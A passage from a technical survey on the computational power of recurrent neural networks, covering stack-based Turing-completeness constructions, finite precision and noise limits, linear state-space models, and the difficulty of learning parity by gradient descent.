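q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16

The stack operations require only additions, multiplications by constants, and the clamp:

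| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 13/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | clamp(4q − 2) | 1 |
| Check for any symbols (0 means empty) | clamp(4q) | 1 |
| Push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 29/64 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 61/64 |
| Pop | 4q − 2(top) − 1 | 1/4 |

A push moves every digit one place to the right and puts the new digit in front. A pop removes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left. In the example, popping leaves 1/4, which is 0.1 in base 4 and represents a stack with a single 0.

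Using only the digits 1 and 3 in base 4 leaves gaps between the possible values of q. Whatever lies underneath, q is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2 if the top symbol is 0, and at least 3/4 if it is 1. No stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4, so the clamp can rise from 0 to 1 within that gap and return the top symbol exactly.

Ordinary binary has no such gap between stacks with a 1 on top and stacks with a 0 on top. A stack holding a single 1 would have the value 1/2, while a stack with a 0 on top of ten 1s would have the value 1/2 − 1/2048. Adding more 1s below the 0 would bring the second value even closer to 1/2, so no continuous function can return exactly 1 for the first stack and exactly 0 for every stack of the second kind.

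Two stacks that differ only in their 20th symbol have values that differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹². The network only has to distinguish them once that symbol reaches the top. By then, 19 pops have each multiplied the difference by 4, increasing it to 1/2. But until then the network must store all the digits, so the proof assumes that a unit's value can have any number of digits.

Other bases work too. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses base 10, so the stack in the example becomes the decimal 0.31.

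*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the construction with a program that checks whether parentheses balance. One stack holds the unread input, and the other holds the opening parentheses that still lack a partner. Let 1 stand for an opening parenthesis and 0 for a closing one. At each step, the machine pops a symbol from the input stack. If it is a 1, the machine pushes a 1 onto the other stack, and if it is a 0, the machine pops a symbol from that stack. For the input (()), the two numbers change as follows:

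| Step | Symbol removed from input | Input stack | Unmatched parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 245/256 | 0 |
| 1 | ( | 53/64 | 3/4 |
| 2 | ( | 5/16 | 15/16 |
| 3 | ) | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | ) | 0 | 0 |

Both stacks end up empty, so the parentheses balance. They would not balance if a closing parenthesis arrived while the second stack was empty, or if that stack still held a symbol at the end.

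### Choosing an operation without multiplication

At each step, the program decides whether to push, pop or leave a stack alone. Gates could select the right result by multiplying it by 1 and the others by 0, but these networks have no gates. Like LSRL programs without gates, Siegelmann and Sontag's construction uses negative inputs to remove the unwanted values. If v is between 0 and 1, and r is either 0 or 1, then:

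r × v = clamp(v + r − 1)

When r is 1, the clamp returns v. When r is 0, v − 1 is never above 0, so the clamp returns 0. This is not a general method for multiplication. If v and r are both 0.5, the formula gives 0 instead of 0.25.

Let k, a, b and p be control signals for keeping the stack as it is, pushing 0, pushing 1 and popping. Exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0. The new value of the stack is then:

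clamp(q + k − 1) + clamp(q/4 + a − 3/4) + clamp(q/4 + b − 1/4) + clamp(4q − 2(top) + p − 2)

For q = 13/16 and p = 1, the first three terms are 0 and the last is 1/4, which is the correct value after a pop.

The control signals come from the controller, which has a separate unit for each state except the starting state. In the starting state, all those units are 0. To detect a particular combination of state and stack symbols, the network needs a logical "and" of several signals. For n signals that are each 0 or 1, this is clamp(sum − n + 1).

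The network takes four steps to simulate one step of the Turing machine. It reads the tops of the stacks, detects the combination of state and symbols, computes the possible new stack values while suppressing all but one, and adds them up. A small counter tracks these four phases, so the network signals the end of the program only after completing a full Turing machine step.

### Size and speed

A program that takes T steps on the Turing machine takes 4T steps on the network, plus a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. The network needs 12s + 50 units, where s is the number of states in the controller of the two-stack machine. Its weights follow mechanically from the program, and the conversion takes only polynomial time (*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2020). Finding suitable weights for an existing program is therefore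 easy, much like compiling software.

Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that s = 84 was enough for a universal machine, which gives 1,058 units. Their earlier construction, in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), needed up to 100,000 units and a much slower encoding that wrote the number n as n ones. By 1995 they had reduced the universal network to 886 units and could simulate machines with several stacks in real time.

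Later networks were smaller still. *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality* (Siegelmann and Margenstern, 1999) cites designs with 96 and 25 units and describes one with nine that multiplies signals together. The nine-unit network simulates a universal system that is much slower than a standard Turing machine. *Turing Computation with Recurrent Artificial Neural Networks* (2015) describes a 259-unit network that runs a universal machine in real time without multiplying signals.

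Real time here refers to the steps of the universal machine, which may need many steps to imitate each step of a program. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural* (2023) mentions a universal machine with six states and four symbols whose running time can grow with the sixth power of the program's. A small universal network is therefore not necessarily efficient, since in the worst case a program that runs ten times as long could take a million times as long to imitate.

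### Smooth units

The clamp is flat below 0 and above 1, so it returns exactly 0 or 1 even if its input is slightly off. Many networks instead use a smooth S-shaped function, which is never completely flat. Kilian and Siegelmann (1996) explain in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* that such a network cannot compute even a logical "and" exactly. If one input is 0, the output still varies slightly with the other input. These small deviations spread through the network and can corrupt the stored data.

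They solved this by storing numbers in the timing of events. Their "alarm clock machine" has several clocks that go off at regular intervals. The machine stores the number n by setting one clock to go off n steps after a reference clock, and adds 1 by delaying that clock by one step. The controller stores nothing between alarms, so its units can settle towards fixed resting values, and the errors they pass on shrink exponentially.

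Each clock has two counters that count up and down. The network stores a count of v as a number close to B^(−v), where B is a constant greater than 2, so each change to the count multiplies or divides the number by B. These operations are nearly exact because most of the numbers are tiny and the S-shaped curve is almost straight near zero. Kilian and Siegelmann sketch a proof that the total error in each clock cycle is small, with every counter's value within 1% of the correct one.

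At least one smooth network is therefore universal, but it may need exponentially more steps than the Turing machine. A stack of 50 symbols, stored as a single count, can become a number as large as 2^50, and the network's clocks have to count that high. The argument covers any activation function that shares a few properties with the S-shaped curve, including being nearly straight around zero and nearly flat far from it. Kilian and Siegelmann conclude that universality may be common among recurrent networks. Some weights in their network are solutions to an equation and may not be fractions, though they conjecture that fractions would be enough.

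### Weights with endless digits

If all the weights are fractions, a Turing machine can simulate the network with exact arithmetic, so the network cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) studied networks whose weights can be any real numbers. The endless digits of such a weight can contain information that no program could compute.

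Suppose we number all possible programs and choose a weight whose nth base-4 digit is 3 if program n eventually halts and 1 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program, but a network with this weight could load it into a stack, pop n − 1 symbols and read the answer for program n. The same method works for any set of yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols. It takes exponential time because n is exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it.

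Networks with real weights can solve a problem in polynomial time exactly when it belongs to the class P/poly. This class contains the problems that logic circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. In the proof, the digits of a single weight encode descriptions of all the circuits, one after another.

Siegelmann and Sontag argue that even these networks are unlikely to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. If they could, an infinite series of complexity classes called the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to one of its lowest levels, which few complexity theorists expect.

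The extra power comes entirely from answers already stored in the weight. In the halting example, no algorithm could produce the weight's digits, so nobody could build the network by following a procedure. Real weights also have no advantage over fractions in a run of limited length. The number of bits that can affect the answer is at most proportional to the number of steps, so a network with suitable fractions as weights would give the same answer. Siegelmann and Sontag intended real weights as a model of physical systems, where a constant such as the stiffness of a spring affects behaviour even if nobody can measure it exactly.

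### One network for every optimiser

Applying the construction to a universal Turing machine gives a recurrent network with fixed weights that can run any optimiser supplied as a program. For example, it can run gradient descent when given a program for gradient descent and a description of a quadratic function, or the simplex method when given a program for that method and a linear programming problem. A recurrent network can therefore implement any optimisation algorithm that can be written as a program, in the sense that there exists a single set of weights that works for all of them.

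Alternatively, the weights could encode a single optimiser, so that the input contains only the problem. This avoids the overhead of simulating one machine on another, but the network can then run only that optimiser.

Either network carries out the optimiser's steps rather than just matching its answers. It stores the current candidate as a string of digits in a stack, which a simple fixed rule can translate back, and each step of the optimiser corresponds to a block of network steps. These blocks can be long. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by long multiplication takes about 1,000 operations on single bits, plus the time to move the head between them. By contrast, the one-unit network described earlier multiplies its state by 0.8 in a single step.

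The universal network also makes it harder to say whether a given network is an optimiser. With the same weights, it can run gradient descent or check parentheses, depending on its input. Under the definition that requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective, it is an optimiser only while it runs a program that has both, so we can't tell whether it is one from its weights alone.

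The network still optimises no better than the program it runs. The proof gives no reason to expect that training would produce such a network. In 1991 Siegelmann and Sontag said they were "ignoring issues of training and practicality of implementation". Their method starts with a finished program, whereas training would have to find both the program and the weights that run it. The network may also need to run for any number of steps after its input ends. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that recurrent networks in deep learning normally take only one step per input item.

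Running a program one step at a time may also be unavoidable. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that a recurrent network with a single ReLU layer can simulate any machine with several stacks, and can therefore solve P-complete problems. These problems, which include linear programming, have polynomial-time algorithms, but computer scientists doubt that parallel hardware can solve them dramatically faster.

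### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Because recurrent networks can run every program, some questions about their behaviour are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. When a simulated program halts, a particular unit changes from 0 to 1. An algorithm that could always predict whether a given unit will ever reach 1 could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

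Siegelmann and Sontag point out that it is also undecidable whether a network will ever settle into an unchanging state, even when we know its weights and starting state exactly. Many networks built for optimisation give their answer by settling, so there can be no general test for whether such a network will ever produce one. Kilian and Siegelmann similarly conclude that networks with smooth units have no computable limit on how long they might run.

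Cotterell and colleagues describe related results that Chen and others proved in 2018 for recurrent language models whose weights are fractions. No algorithm can always decide whether two such models assign the same probabilities to every string, or always find the string to which a model gives the highest probability. Finding that string is an optimisation problem. The proof constructs a model from a given program so that some string has a probability of at least 0.25 if the program halts, and every string has a probability below 0.12 if it never halts.

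These undecidability results depend on the kind of unit. If every unit outputs only 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states, so one can run it until a state repeats and see whether it has settled. For networks with continuous values, undecidability rules out only a method that works for all of them. Hopfield networks and the learned optimisers with convergence guarantees are restricted so that their behaviour can be proved.

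## What remains of Turing completeness with finite precision, noise and limited time?

The proof that recurrent networks can run every program assumes that a unit's value may have any number of digits and that the network may take any number of steps between one input and the next. Real networks meet neither assumption. According to Cotterell and colleagues, under realistic limits on both, networks of on-off units recognise only regular languages, the lowest class in the standard hierarchy of formal languages (sets of strings), while recurrent networks without those limits reach the highest class.

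### Finitely many states

If a network has N units and stores each value in p bits, its state takes up Np bits, so the network has at most 2^(Np) possible states. A fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the input, which makes the network a finite automaton. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages.

A network with 1,000 units of 32 bits has up to 2^32,000 states, or about 10^9,633. It still cannot count without limit, so it cannot always check whether a row of a's is followed by equally many b's. There are more possible numbers of a's than states, so two different numbers must leave the network in the same state. If the number of b's that follow matches one of them, the correct answers for the two differ, but the network gives the same answer for both. The undecidability results also no longer apply, because the number of states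 is finite.

Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky proved that networks of on-off units are equivalent to finite automata, as *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) recounts. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves the same for one-layer finite-precision ReLU networks and for gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM.

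These results do not contradict Siegelmann and Sontag's. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, attribute the apparent conflict to different assumptions about arithmetic. They also warn against treating finite precision as exact arithmetic with a small error, because rounding breaks some of the laws that proofs rely on. For example, addition is not associative in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, where (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ is 0 but 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) is 1.

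The usual reply to the finite-automaton argument, that every physical computer is a finite automaton too, is sound. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits and therefore finitely many states, but it can still run an optimiser. So we can infer little from finiteness alone about what a laptop or a network can do. It is more useful to ask how much memory and time a given optimiser needs, and whether a given network has them.

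### How much memory an optimiser needs

Gradient descent with momentum has to store the current candidate and the previous move. For a million variables at 32 bits each, that takes 64 million bits. A recurrent network with 1,000 units at the same precision holds 32,000 bits, which is 2,000 times too few. No choice of weights can close this gap, because the optimiser has far more possible states than the network.

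A network with two million units would have enough room, but connecting every unit to every other would require four trillion weights, or 16 terabytes at 32 bits each. A practical design would therefore leave out most connections, or store the candidate outside the network and give each variable its own small state, as the learned optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues does. A smaller state can also be enough if the candidates can be compressed.

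A network may have enough bits and still be unable to use them. In a linear recurrent network, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input, with no function s applied. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear network with n units in each of L layers can reproduce an input at most L(n − 1) steps later. One layer of 100 units can therefore reproduce an input up to 99 steps later, and ten such layers can do so up to 990 steps later. A single layer would need 991 units to match the ten layers, and about five times as many weights as they have in total.

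*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) describes a more extreme gap. For one family of automata, a recurrent model whose updates consist of weighted sums and added constants needs a number of bits proportional to the number of states, if it must make each transition in one update without external memory. By comparison, twenty bits are enough to number a million states.

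### The stack construction in floating-point arithmetic

In *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, Jonathan Bates implemented two versions of Siegelmann and Sontag's network, which stores each stack in a single number, and found how soon ordinary arithmetic fails.

One version takes a single network step for each step of the program and writes its stacks in base 40. It uses 64-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 53 significant binary digits. The fraction 1/40 has no exact binary form, so the computer has to round, with an error of about 2⁻⁵³. A pop multiplies the stored number by 40, and the error along with it. After k pops in a row the error is about:

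40^k × 2⁻⁵³

The error is 0.00000001 after five pops and 0.03 after nine. A tenth pop would bring it to 1.2, more than the whole range of stack values. Bates therefore puts the limit at nine reliable pops, enough to check eight parentheses.

The other version takes four network steps per program step and uses base 4 and 32-bit numbers. Bates describes it as stable for typical inputs. Dividing by 4 shifts a binary number by two places, so base 4 avoids rounding as long as all the digits fit. But a 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, and each stack symbol takes two. If we push 0 repeatedly onto an empty stack, the stored number stops changing after 12 pushes, so it no longer records how many 0s were pushed.

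A unit of this kind cannot hold even one 32-bit variable as a string of bits. For the optimiser with a million variables, the two stacks would need numbers totalling 128 million binary digits.

### Which networks can count

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, found that the recurrent designs that were then standard differ in their ability to count when they have finite precision and one step per input. An LSTM can add 1 to a stored number or subtract 1 from it by setting its gates to 0 or 1, and large inputs to the gates do this reliably. A ReLU network can count with two units, one for additions and one for subtractions. A GRU replaces its old value with a weighted average of that value and a new one between −1 and 1, so its state stays in that range and it can count only in small steps, which require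 precise gate values. Simple recurrent networks with an S-shaped activation function have a similar problem.

Weiss and colleagues then trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The training examples had at most 100 of each letter. The LSTM remained accurate up to 256, and one of its stored numbers visibly rose with each a and fell with each b. The GRU began to accept strings with one b too many at 39, well within its training range. On random test strings, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU 87% of the time.

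The LSTM's counter was still imperfect because training had not pushed the gates all the way to 0 or 1. If each *a* adds 0.99 and each *b* subtracts 0.98, the difference builds up until the count is off by a whole letter.

The number format limits how high an LSTM can count, although Weiss and colleagues call its counting unbounded. A 32-bit floating-point counter that goes up by 1 stops at 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, because adding 1 again rounds back to the same value. Strictly, the LSTM is therefore a finite automaton like the GRU. Their difference in counting ability still matters in practice, since an optimiser that counts its steps, for example to reduce its step size over time, is unlikely to need a higher number.

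### Linear recurrent networks

Many newer recurrent language models, including DeltaNet and state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, are linear from one step to the next and apply non-linear functions only between layers. This allows computers to process a long sequence in parallel. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, confirm that state-space models with fixed-width arithmetic can recognise only regular languages. Some of these models cannot recognise every regular language.

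A simple test is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A linear unit can solve it by multiplying its state by −1 at every 1 and by 1 at every 0. Suppose, however, that the multiplier a cannot be negative. For a row of 1s, the update is:

h(t+1) = a h(t) + c

Each change in h is then a times the previous change, so h never reverses direction. It either settles or keeps growing, so it cannot alternate between "odd" and "even" forever.

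Grazzi and colleagues extended this argument to networks whose multiplier is a matrix. A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or flips certain directions. According to Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, the group proved that finite-precision linear networks cannot solve parity if their matrices have only positive eigenvalues.

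In DeltaNet, a negative eigenvalue corresponds to a gradient step that overshoots. Each step multiplies the error for the current key by 1 − β, where β is the step size and the key has length 1. With β between 0 and 1, the error shrinks and keeps its sign. With β = 2, the error changes sign and stays the same size. This step size is useless for minimising the error, but it gives the layer the sign change it needs to compute parity. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that allowing negative eigenvalues is important for DeltaNet's ability to track a changing situation.

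*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports that counting modulo m requires eigenvalues that are not real numbers, unless m is a power of two. To count in threes, for example, the state has to rotate. One DeltaNet step with β = 2 is a reflection, and repeating the same reflection only switches the state back and forth. Two reflections in mirrors 60 degrees apart make a rotation of 120 degrees, so applying both at each input returns the state to its starting point after three inputs. *DeltaProduct* (2025) makes this possible by taking several gradient steps per input instead of one.

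A harder test is to track five objects through a long series of rearrangements, like a shell game with five cups. *Olmo Hybrid* explains that, if widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, S4 and Mamba cannot do this for sequences of every length. Some linear networks with more flexible matrices can. Some state-space models with complex-valued multipliers can in theory track rearrangements of three objects, but *Rethinking State Tracking* notes that they often fail to learn a solution that works on longer sequences.

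The number format also matters. Nowak and colleagues show that a type of state-space model that cannot solve parity in floating-point arithmetic can solve it with unsigned integers. For example, in 8-bit integers that wrap around to 0 after 255, multiplying by 255 has the same effect as multiplying by −1.

A linear layer can run gradient descent on a quadratic function, but projected gradient descent is not linear and needs a separate layer for each step, as it would in LSRL.

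### Memory that grows

Turing completeness requires unlimited memory, but a growing set of numbers can provide it even if each number has limited precision. Chung and Siegelmann (2021) use this approach in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their network holds only the part of the Turing machine's tape near the head. Two external stacks store the rest, one for each side of the head, and each stack entry is a number that encodes several symbols.

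Suppose each number can hold three symbols and the left side of the tape contains eight. Two symbols stay in the network and the other six form two entries in the stack. When the head has used up the two nearby symbols, the network pops the next entry, which contains three more. When the head moves the other way and the network's number is full, the network pushes it onto the stack. An extra unit for each side tracks how many of that side's symbols are in the network. With these stacks, 54 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, even if each number holds only two symbols.

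Chung and Siegelmann also proved that, without the external stacks, a network of bounded precision can simulate a machine with a tape of F symbols with a number of units proportional to F/p, where p is the number of symbols per unit. For the optimiser with 64 million bits of memory and 12 symbols per unit, the tape alone would need about 5.3 million units. That is less than three times as many as a network would need if it stored each 32-bit number directly in one unit.

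Backpropagation cannot train these external stacks directly, because pushing and popping are all-or-nothing operations. Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, designed a stack that changes smoothly by allowing partial pushes and pops. Each position in the stack has one unit for each possible symbol, with values close to 0 or 1. A push mixes each position with the one above it, and a pop mixes it with the one below.

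After each update, the network passes its values through a steep S-shaped curve centred on 1/2. If a value that should be 1 is 0.9, a curve with a steepness of 20 returns 0.9997, which reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.0003. A pop in the single-number stack would have multiplied the error by 4. Stogin and colleagues proved that, with a steep enough curve, the network stays close to the ideal stack machine for strings of any length, although the number of units must still grow with the depth of the stack. They also say that the method extends to Turing machines.

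Designs with a memory of fixed size are not Turing complete. One example is the neural Turing machine, a trainable network that reads from and writes to a separate bank of numbers. Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* that it can simulate only Turing machines with limited tape. That may be enough to implement an optimiser of known size.

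### Noise

Finite precision introduces the same rounding errors every time, but analogue hardware and biological neurons also have random noise. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even arbitrarily small amounts of such noise reduce networks with continuous values to the power of finite automata, if the networks must give the right answer with a probability clearly above one half. For example, if a unit has a value between 0 and 1 and noise can shift it by up to 0.01 either way, only about 50 values can be told apart reliably. The unit therefore holds less than six bits, however many digits its value has.

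A network can still behave as a finite automaton if the noise has a strict upper limit, because its states can be far enough apart that the noise never confuses them. Gaussian noise has no such limit and can occasionally produce a shift of any size. Maass and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1999 that networks with this kind of noise can recognise only those regular languages in which a fixed number of the most recent symbols determines whether a string belongs to the language. Such a network cannot, for example, reliably remember whether a long string began with the letter a.

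If two copies of a network start in different states and receive identical inputs, the noise can carry both to the same places, so the probabilities of their next states overlap. If the overlap is always at least 1%, the difference between the two sets of probabilities shrinks by at least 1% per step. After 500 steps, less than 0.7% of it remains, so no one can reliably tell from their states which copy started where.

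The practical effect of this memory loss depends on the amount of noise. If the overlap were one part in a trillion, the difference would be guaranteed to halve only after about 700 billion steps. Errors in digital hardware are rare enough that the theorem places no practical limit on most runs.

If the objective is stored in the weights or supplied again at every step, many optimisers also do not need to retain their starting point, because their steps shrink old errors. A network that stores the problem description in its state is more vulnerable to noise, which can gradually change the problem it is solving.

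### Steps per input

A network that takes one step per input and must answer when the input ends has only 110 steps for a least-squares problem described by 110 numbers. Plain gradient descent may need about 350 steps, as in the earlier comparison with momentum, so a network that performs one gradient step per update would not finish in time, even if it could begin before it had the whole problem. If it could run for another 350 steps without new input, it could solve the problem with the same weights and memory.

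Extra time makes a much larger difference for some machines. Weiss and colleagues note that an automaton with two unlimited counters can run any program if it has unlimited time. With one step per symbol, it cannot check whether the second half of a string mirrors the first. After 100 symbols, two counters that move by at most 1 per step have at most 201², or 40,401, combinations of values, too few to distinguish the 2^100 possible strings of 0s and 1s. With unlimited time, the counters can reach the enormous values needed to encode a whole string. The extra power therefore comes partly from extra memory, which a real counter with a fixed number of bits does not have.

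A few more steps per input can also help a network with a fixed amount of memory. *DeltaProduct* uses them to combine reflections into rotations. Steifer gives a DeltaNet layer each bit of a string twice, and the two updates together let it solve parity without negative eigenvalues.

More steps cannot make up for too little memory. Steifer proves this with a task in which a network first reads n bits and then receives a position j. It must output the bit at position j, flipped if the string contains an odd number of 1s. The answers for all n positions narrow the string down to at most two possibilities, so the network must have at least 2^(n−1) possible states just before it receives j. A network made only of DeltaNet layers therefore needs at least n − 1 bits of state, even if it can run for any number of steps after receiving j. Adding two attention layers removes this requirement because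 they can look up the requested bit in the original input.

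## Can training find the networks that the proofs construct?

Computing the parity of a bit string takes only one bit of memory, and two ReLU units are enough:

u(t+1) = ReLU(u(t) − 2v(t) + x(t))

v(t+1) = ReLU(u(t) − 2v(t) + x(t) − 1)

Here x(t) is the next bit, and u − 2v is 1 if the network has read an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. If u − 2v is 1 and the next bit is also 1, u becomes 2 and v becomes 1, so u − 2v returns to 0.

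Now suppose that only some positions in the string count, and a learner has to work out which ones from examples. Each example is a random string of n bits together with the parity of the bits at those positions. Small networks can still represent the parity of any subset of the bits. One layer of about 3n/2 ReLUs is enough if the network receives the whole string at once. But when Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks with 10n ReLUs on this task in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), accuracy stayed at chance once n reached about 30. They note that the difficulty comes from not knowing which bits count. If every bit counts, a suitable LSTM can solve the problem.

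### Why the gradient hardly depends on the subset

Let h(x) be the correct label for string x, written as +1 for even and −1 for odd, and let p(x) be the network's output. The loss is the average of ½(p(x) − h(x))² over all strings. For any one weight, let p′(x) be the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient of the loss is then:

(average of p(x) p′(x)) − (average of h(x) p′(x))

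Only the second average depends on the hidden subset. It measures the correlation between p′ and the correct parity function.

Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of p′'s correlations with all the parity functions therefore add up to at most the average of p′², which means p′ cannot correlate strongly with many of them. There are 2^n parity functions, one for each subset, so for a randomly chosen subset the expected squared correlation is at most 1/2^n times the average of p′².

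The part of the gradient that depends on the subset is therefore typically at least 2^(n/2) times smaller than p′. This factor is about 33,000 for 30 bits and 10¹⁵ for 100 bits. At 100 bits, that part of the gradient is far smaller than the 32-bit rounding error for a number the size of p′. The proof holds for any network design, so adding layers, units or recurrence does not help unless it makes p′ exponentially large.

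Each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which positions belong to the subset. With 30 bits, 40 random examples are enough to identify the subset more than 99.9% of the time. A short program can solve these equations quickly by Gaussian elimination, even though gradient descent makes no progress on the same task.

Parities are easier to learn when they depend on only a few input bits. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 positions out of 100, but about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that gradient descent with slightly noisy full gradients can efficiently learn random parities of k bits only if k stays constant as the input length n grows.

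### The scope of the hardness result

Michael Kearns proved the underlying theorem that no efficient learner using statistical queries can learn every parity function. Such a learner asks for the average of some quantity over all possible examples and receives an answer with a small error, but never sees individual examples. Gradient descent on the full loss fits this description, because each gradient is an average.

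Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that ReLU networks whose width is proportional to n can represent all parities of n bits. Such networks can therefore represent targets that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomially many steps. This is a worst-case result, and Furman and colleagues note that gradient descent might still learn most targets efficiently.

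They also question whether poor local minima are what make gradient descent fail. They studied tree tensor networks, simpler models that combine their inputs in a tree of multiplications and can also represent parity. If the weights are the smallest that produce a given output, every local minimum in these models is a global one. Gradient descent may instead fail because of extremely flat regions. For the parity of n bits, they found a half-trained state from which moving a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 32 bits and r = 0.1, that is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. They proved this only for tree tensor networks, so ReLU networks may fail for other reasons.

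The theorem concerns full gradients with small errors. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the argument to averages over a finite training set. In practice, training usually computes each gradient from a small batch of examples. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), Abbe, Kamath and colleagues found that what gradient descent can learn then depends on the batch size and on how coarsely the computer rounds the gradients. If it rounds them to multiples of 1/1024 and each batch has fewer than 128 examples, gradient descent on a specially designed network can imitate any learning algorithm that works from examples. With the same rounding and batches much larger than a million, it can do no more than a statistical query learner.

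Batch size matters because a gradient from one example can contain the whole example. In an average over a million examples, each contributes only a millionth, and rounding hides it. The small-batch result relies on a network built for the purpose, so it does not show that ordinary networks learn parity.

Other limits apply to every training method. If one-way functions exist, as cryptography requires, no polynomial-time method can learn every function that polynomial-size networks can compute. Abbe and colleagues also point out that minimising the training error of a network with only two hidden units is NP-hard, even when some setting of its weights fits the data perfectly.

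None of this proves that optimisers are hard to learn. Parity is unusual because a network that uses all but one of the relevant bits is still right only half the time. An optimiser's error often falls gradually as its parameters improve. If the one-unit network from the beginning has a constant of 0.5 instead of 0.6, it settles on 2.5 instead of 3, and the error shrinks smoothly as the constant rises towards 0.6, so training can correct it. Training has much less guidance when a network has to discover a long program in which one wrong instruction ruins the result.

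### How many examples are needed

Even with unlimited computing time, a learner needs enough examples to rule out wrong answers. The usual measure of the flexibility of a class of functions is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels matches some function in the class. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, recounts the classic result that a class has a distribution-free learning guarantee exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The guarantee means that a fixed number of examples is enough to reach a given accuracy and confidence, whichever function in the class is the target and whatever distribution the inputs come from.

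A class that can express every program has infinite VC dimension, because for any list of inputs and labels, some program stores the list as a table. Suppose a learner receives m examples drawn from 2m equally likely inputs. At least m inputs remain unseen, and for each possible labelling of them, some program produces it. If the labels are random, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average, so its expected error is at least 25%. This holds for every m, so no number of examples is enough to learn every target. The proof of the no-free-lunch theorem uses similar reasoning.

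Limiting the number of weights does not solve the problem if each weight can have unlimited digits. In Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, one weight can hold a table of any length. Koiran and Sontag (1998), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of recurrent neural networks*, found that the VC dimension of recurrent networks depends on the length of the input as well as on the number of weights. If the activation function is a fixed non-linear polynomial, the dimension is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows with the input length even when the number of weights stays the same.

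Finite precision limits the number of examples a network needs in order to generalise. A network design with 1,000 weights of 32 bits can produce at most 2^32,000 functions, so its VC dimension is at most 32,000. A function that is wrong more than 5% of the time has a chance below 0.95^m of fitting m random examples. With about 433,000 examples, there is less than a 1% chance that any such function in the class fits them all, so a network that does fit them is almost certainly at least 95% accurate on new examples from the same source.

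A preference for simple solutions can reduce this number greatly, even for the class of all programs. It works by dividing the permitted 1% chance of failure among the programs, halving a program's share for each extra bit of length. If a 1,000-bit program fits the data, about 13,600 examples are enough for the same guarantee. Longer programs need more examples, so no single number is enough for all programs.

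These calculations cover the number of examples needed, but not the work of finding a program that fits them. For parity, a few dozen examples identify the subset, but gradient descent cannot find it. No algorithm can always find the shortest program that fits the data, and even if the programs' running time is limited, the obvious search takes exponentially long. Whether ordinary training favours simple solutions is a separate question. Abbe and colleagues note that large networks usually have many settings of the weights that fit the training data perfectly, most of which would do badly on new data. Gradient methods tend towards particular ones, which may explain why they often generalise well.

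#### Turing machines from few examples

Under the definition in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (Wei, Chen and Ma, 2021), a family of networks approximates a class of functions only if minimising some measure of error on a modest number of examples produces an accurate network. This excludes constructions that hide the answer in the digits of a weight.

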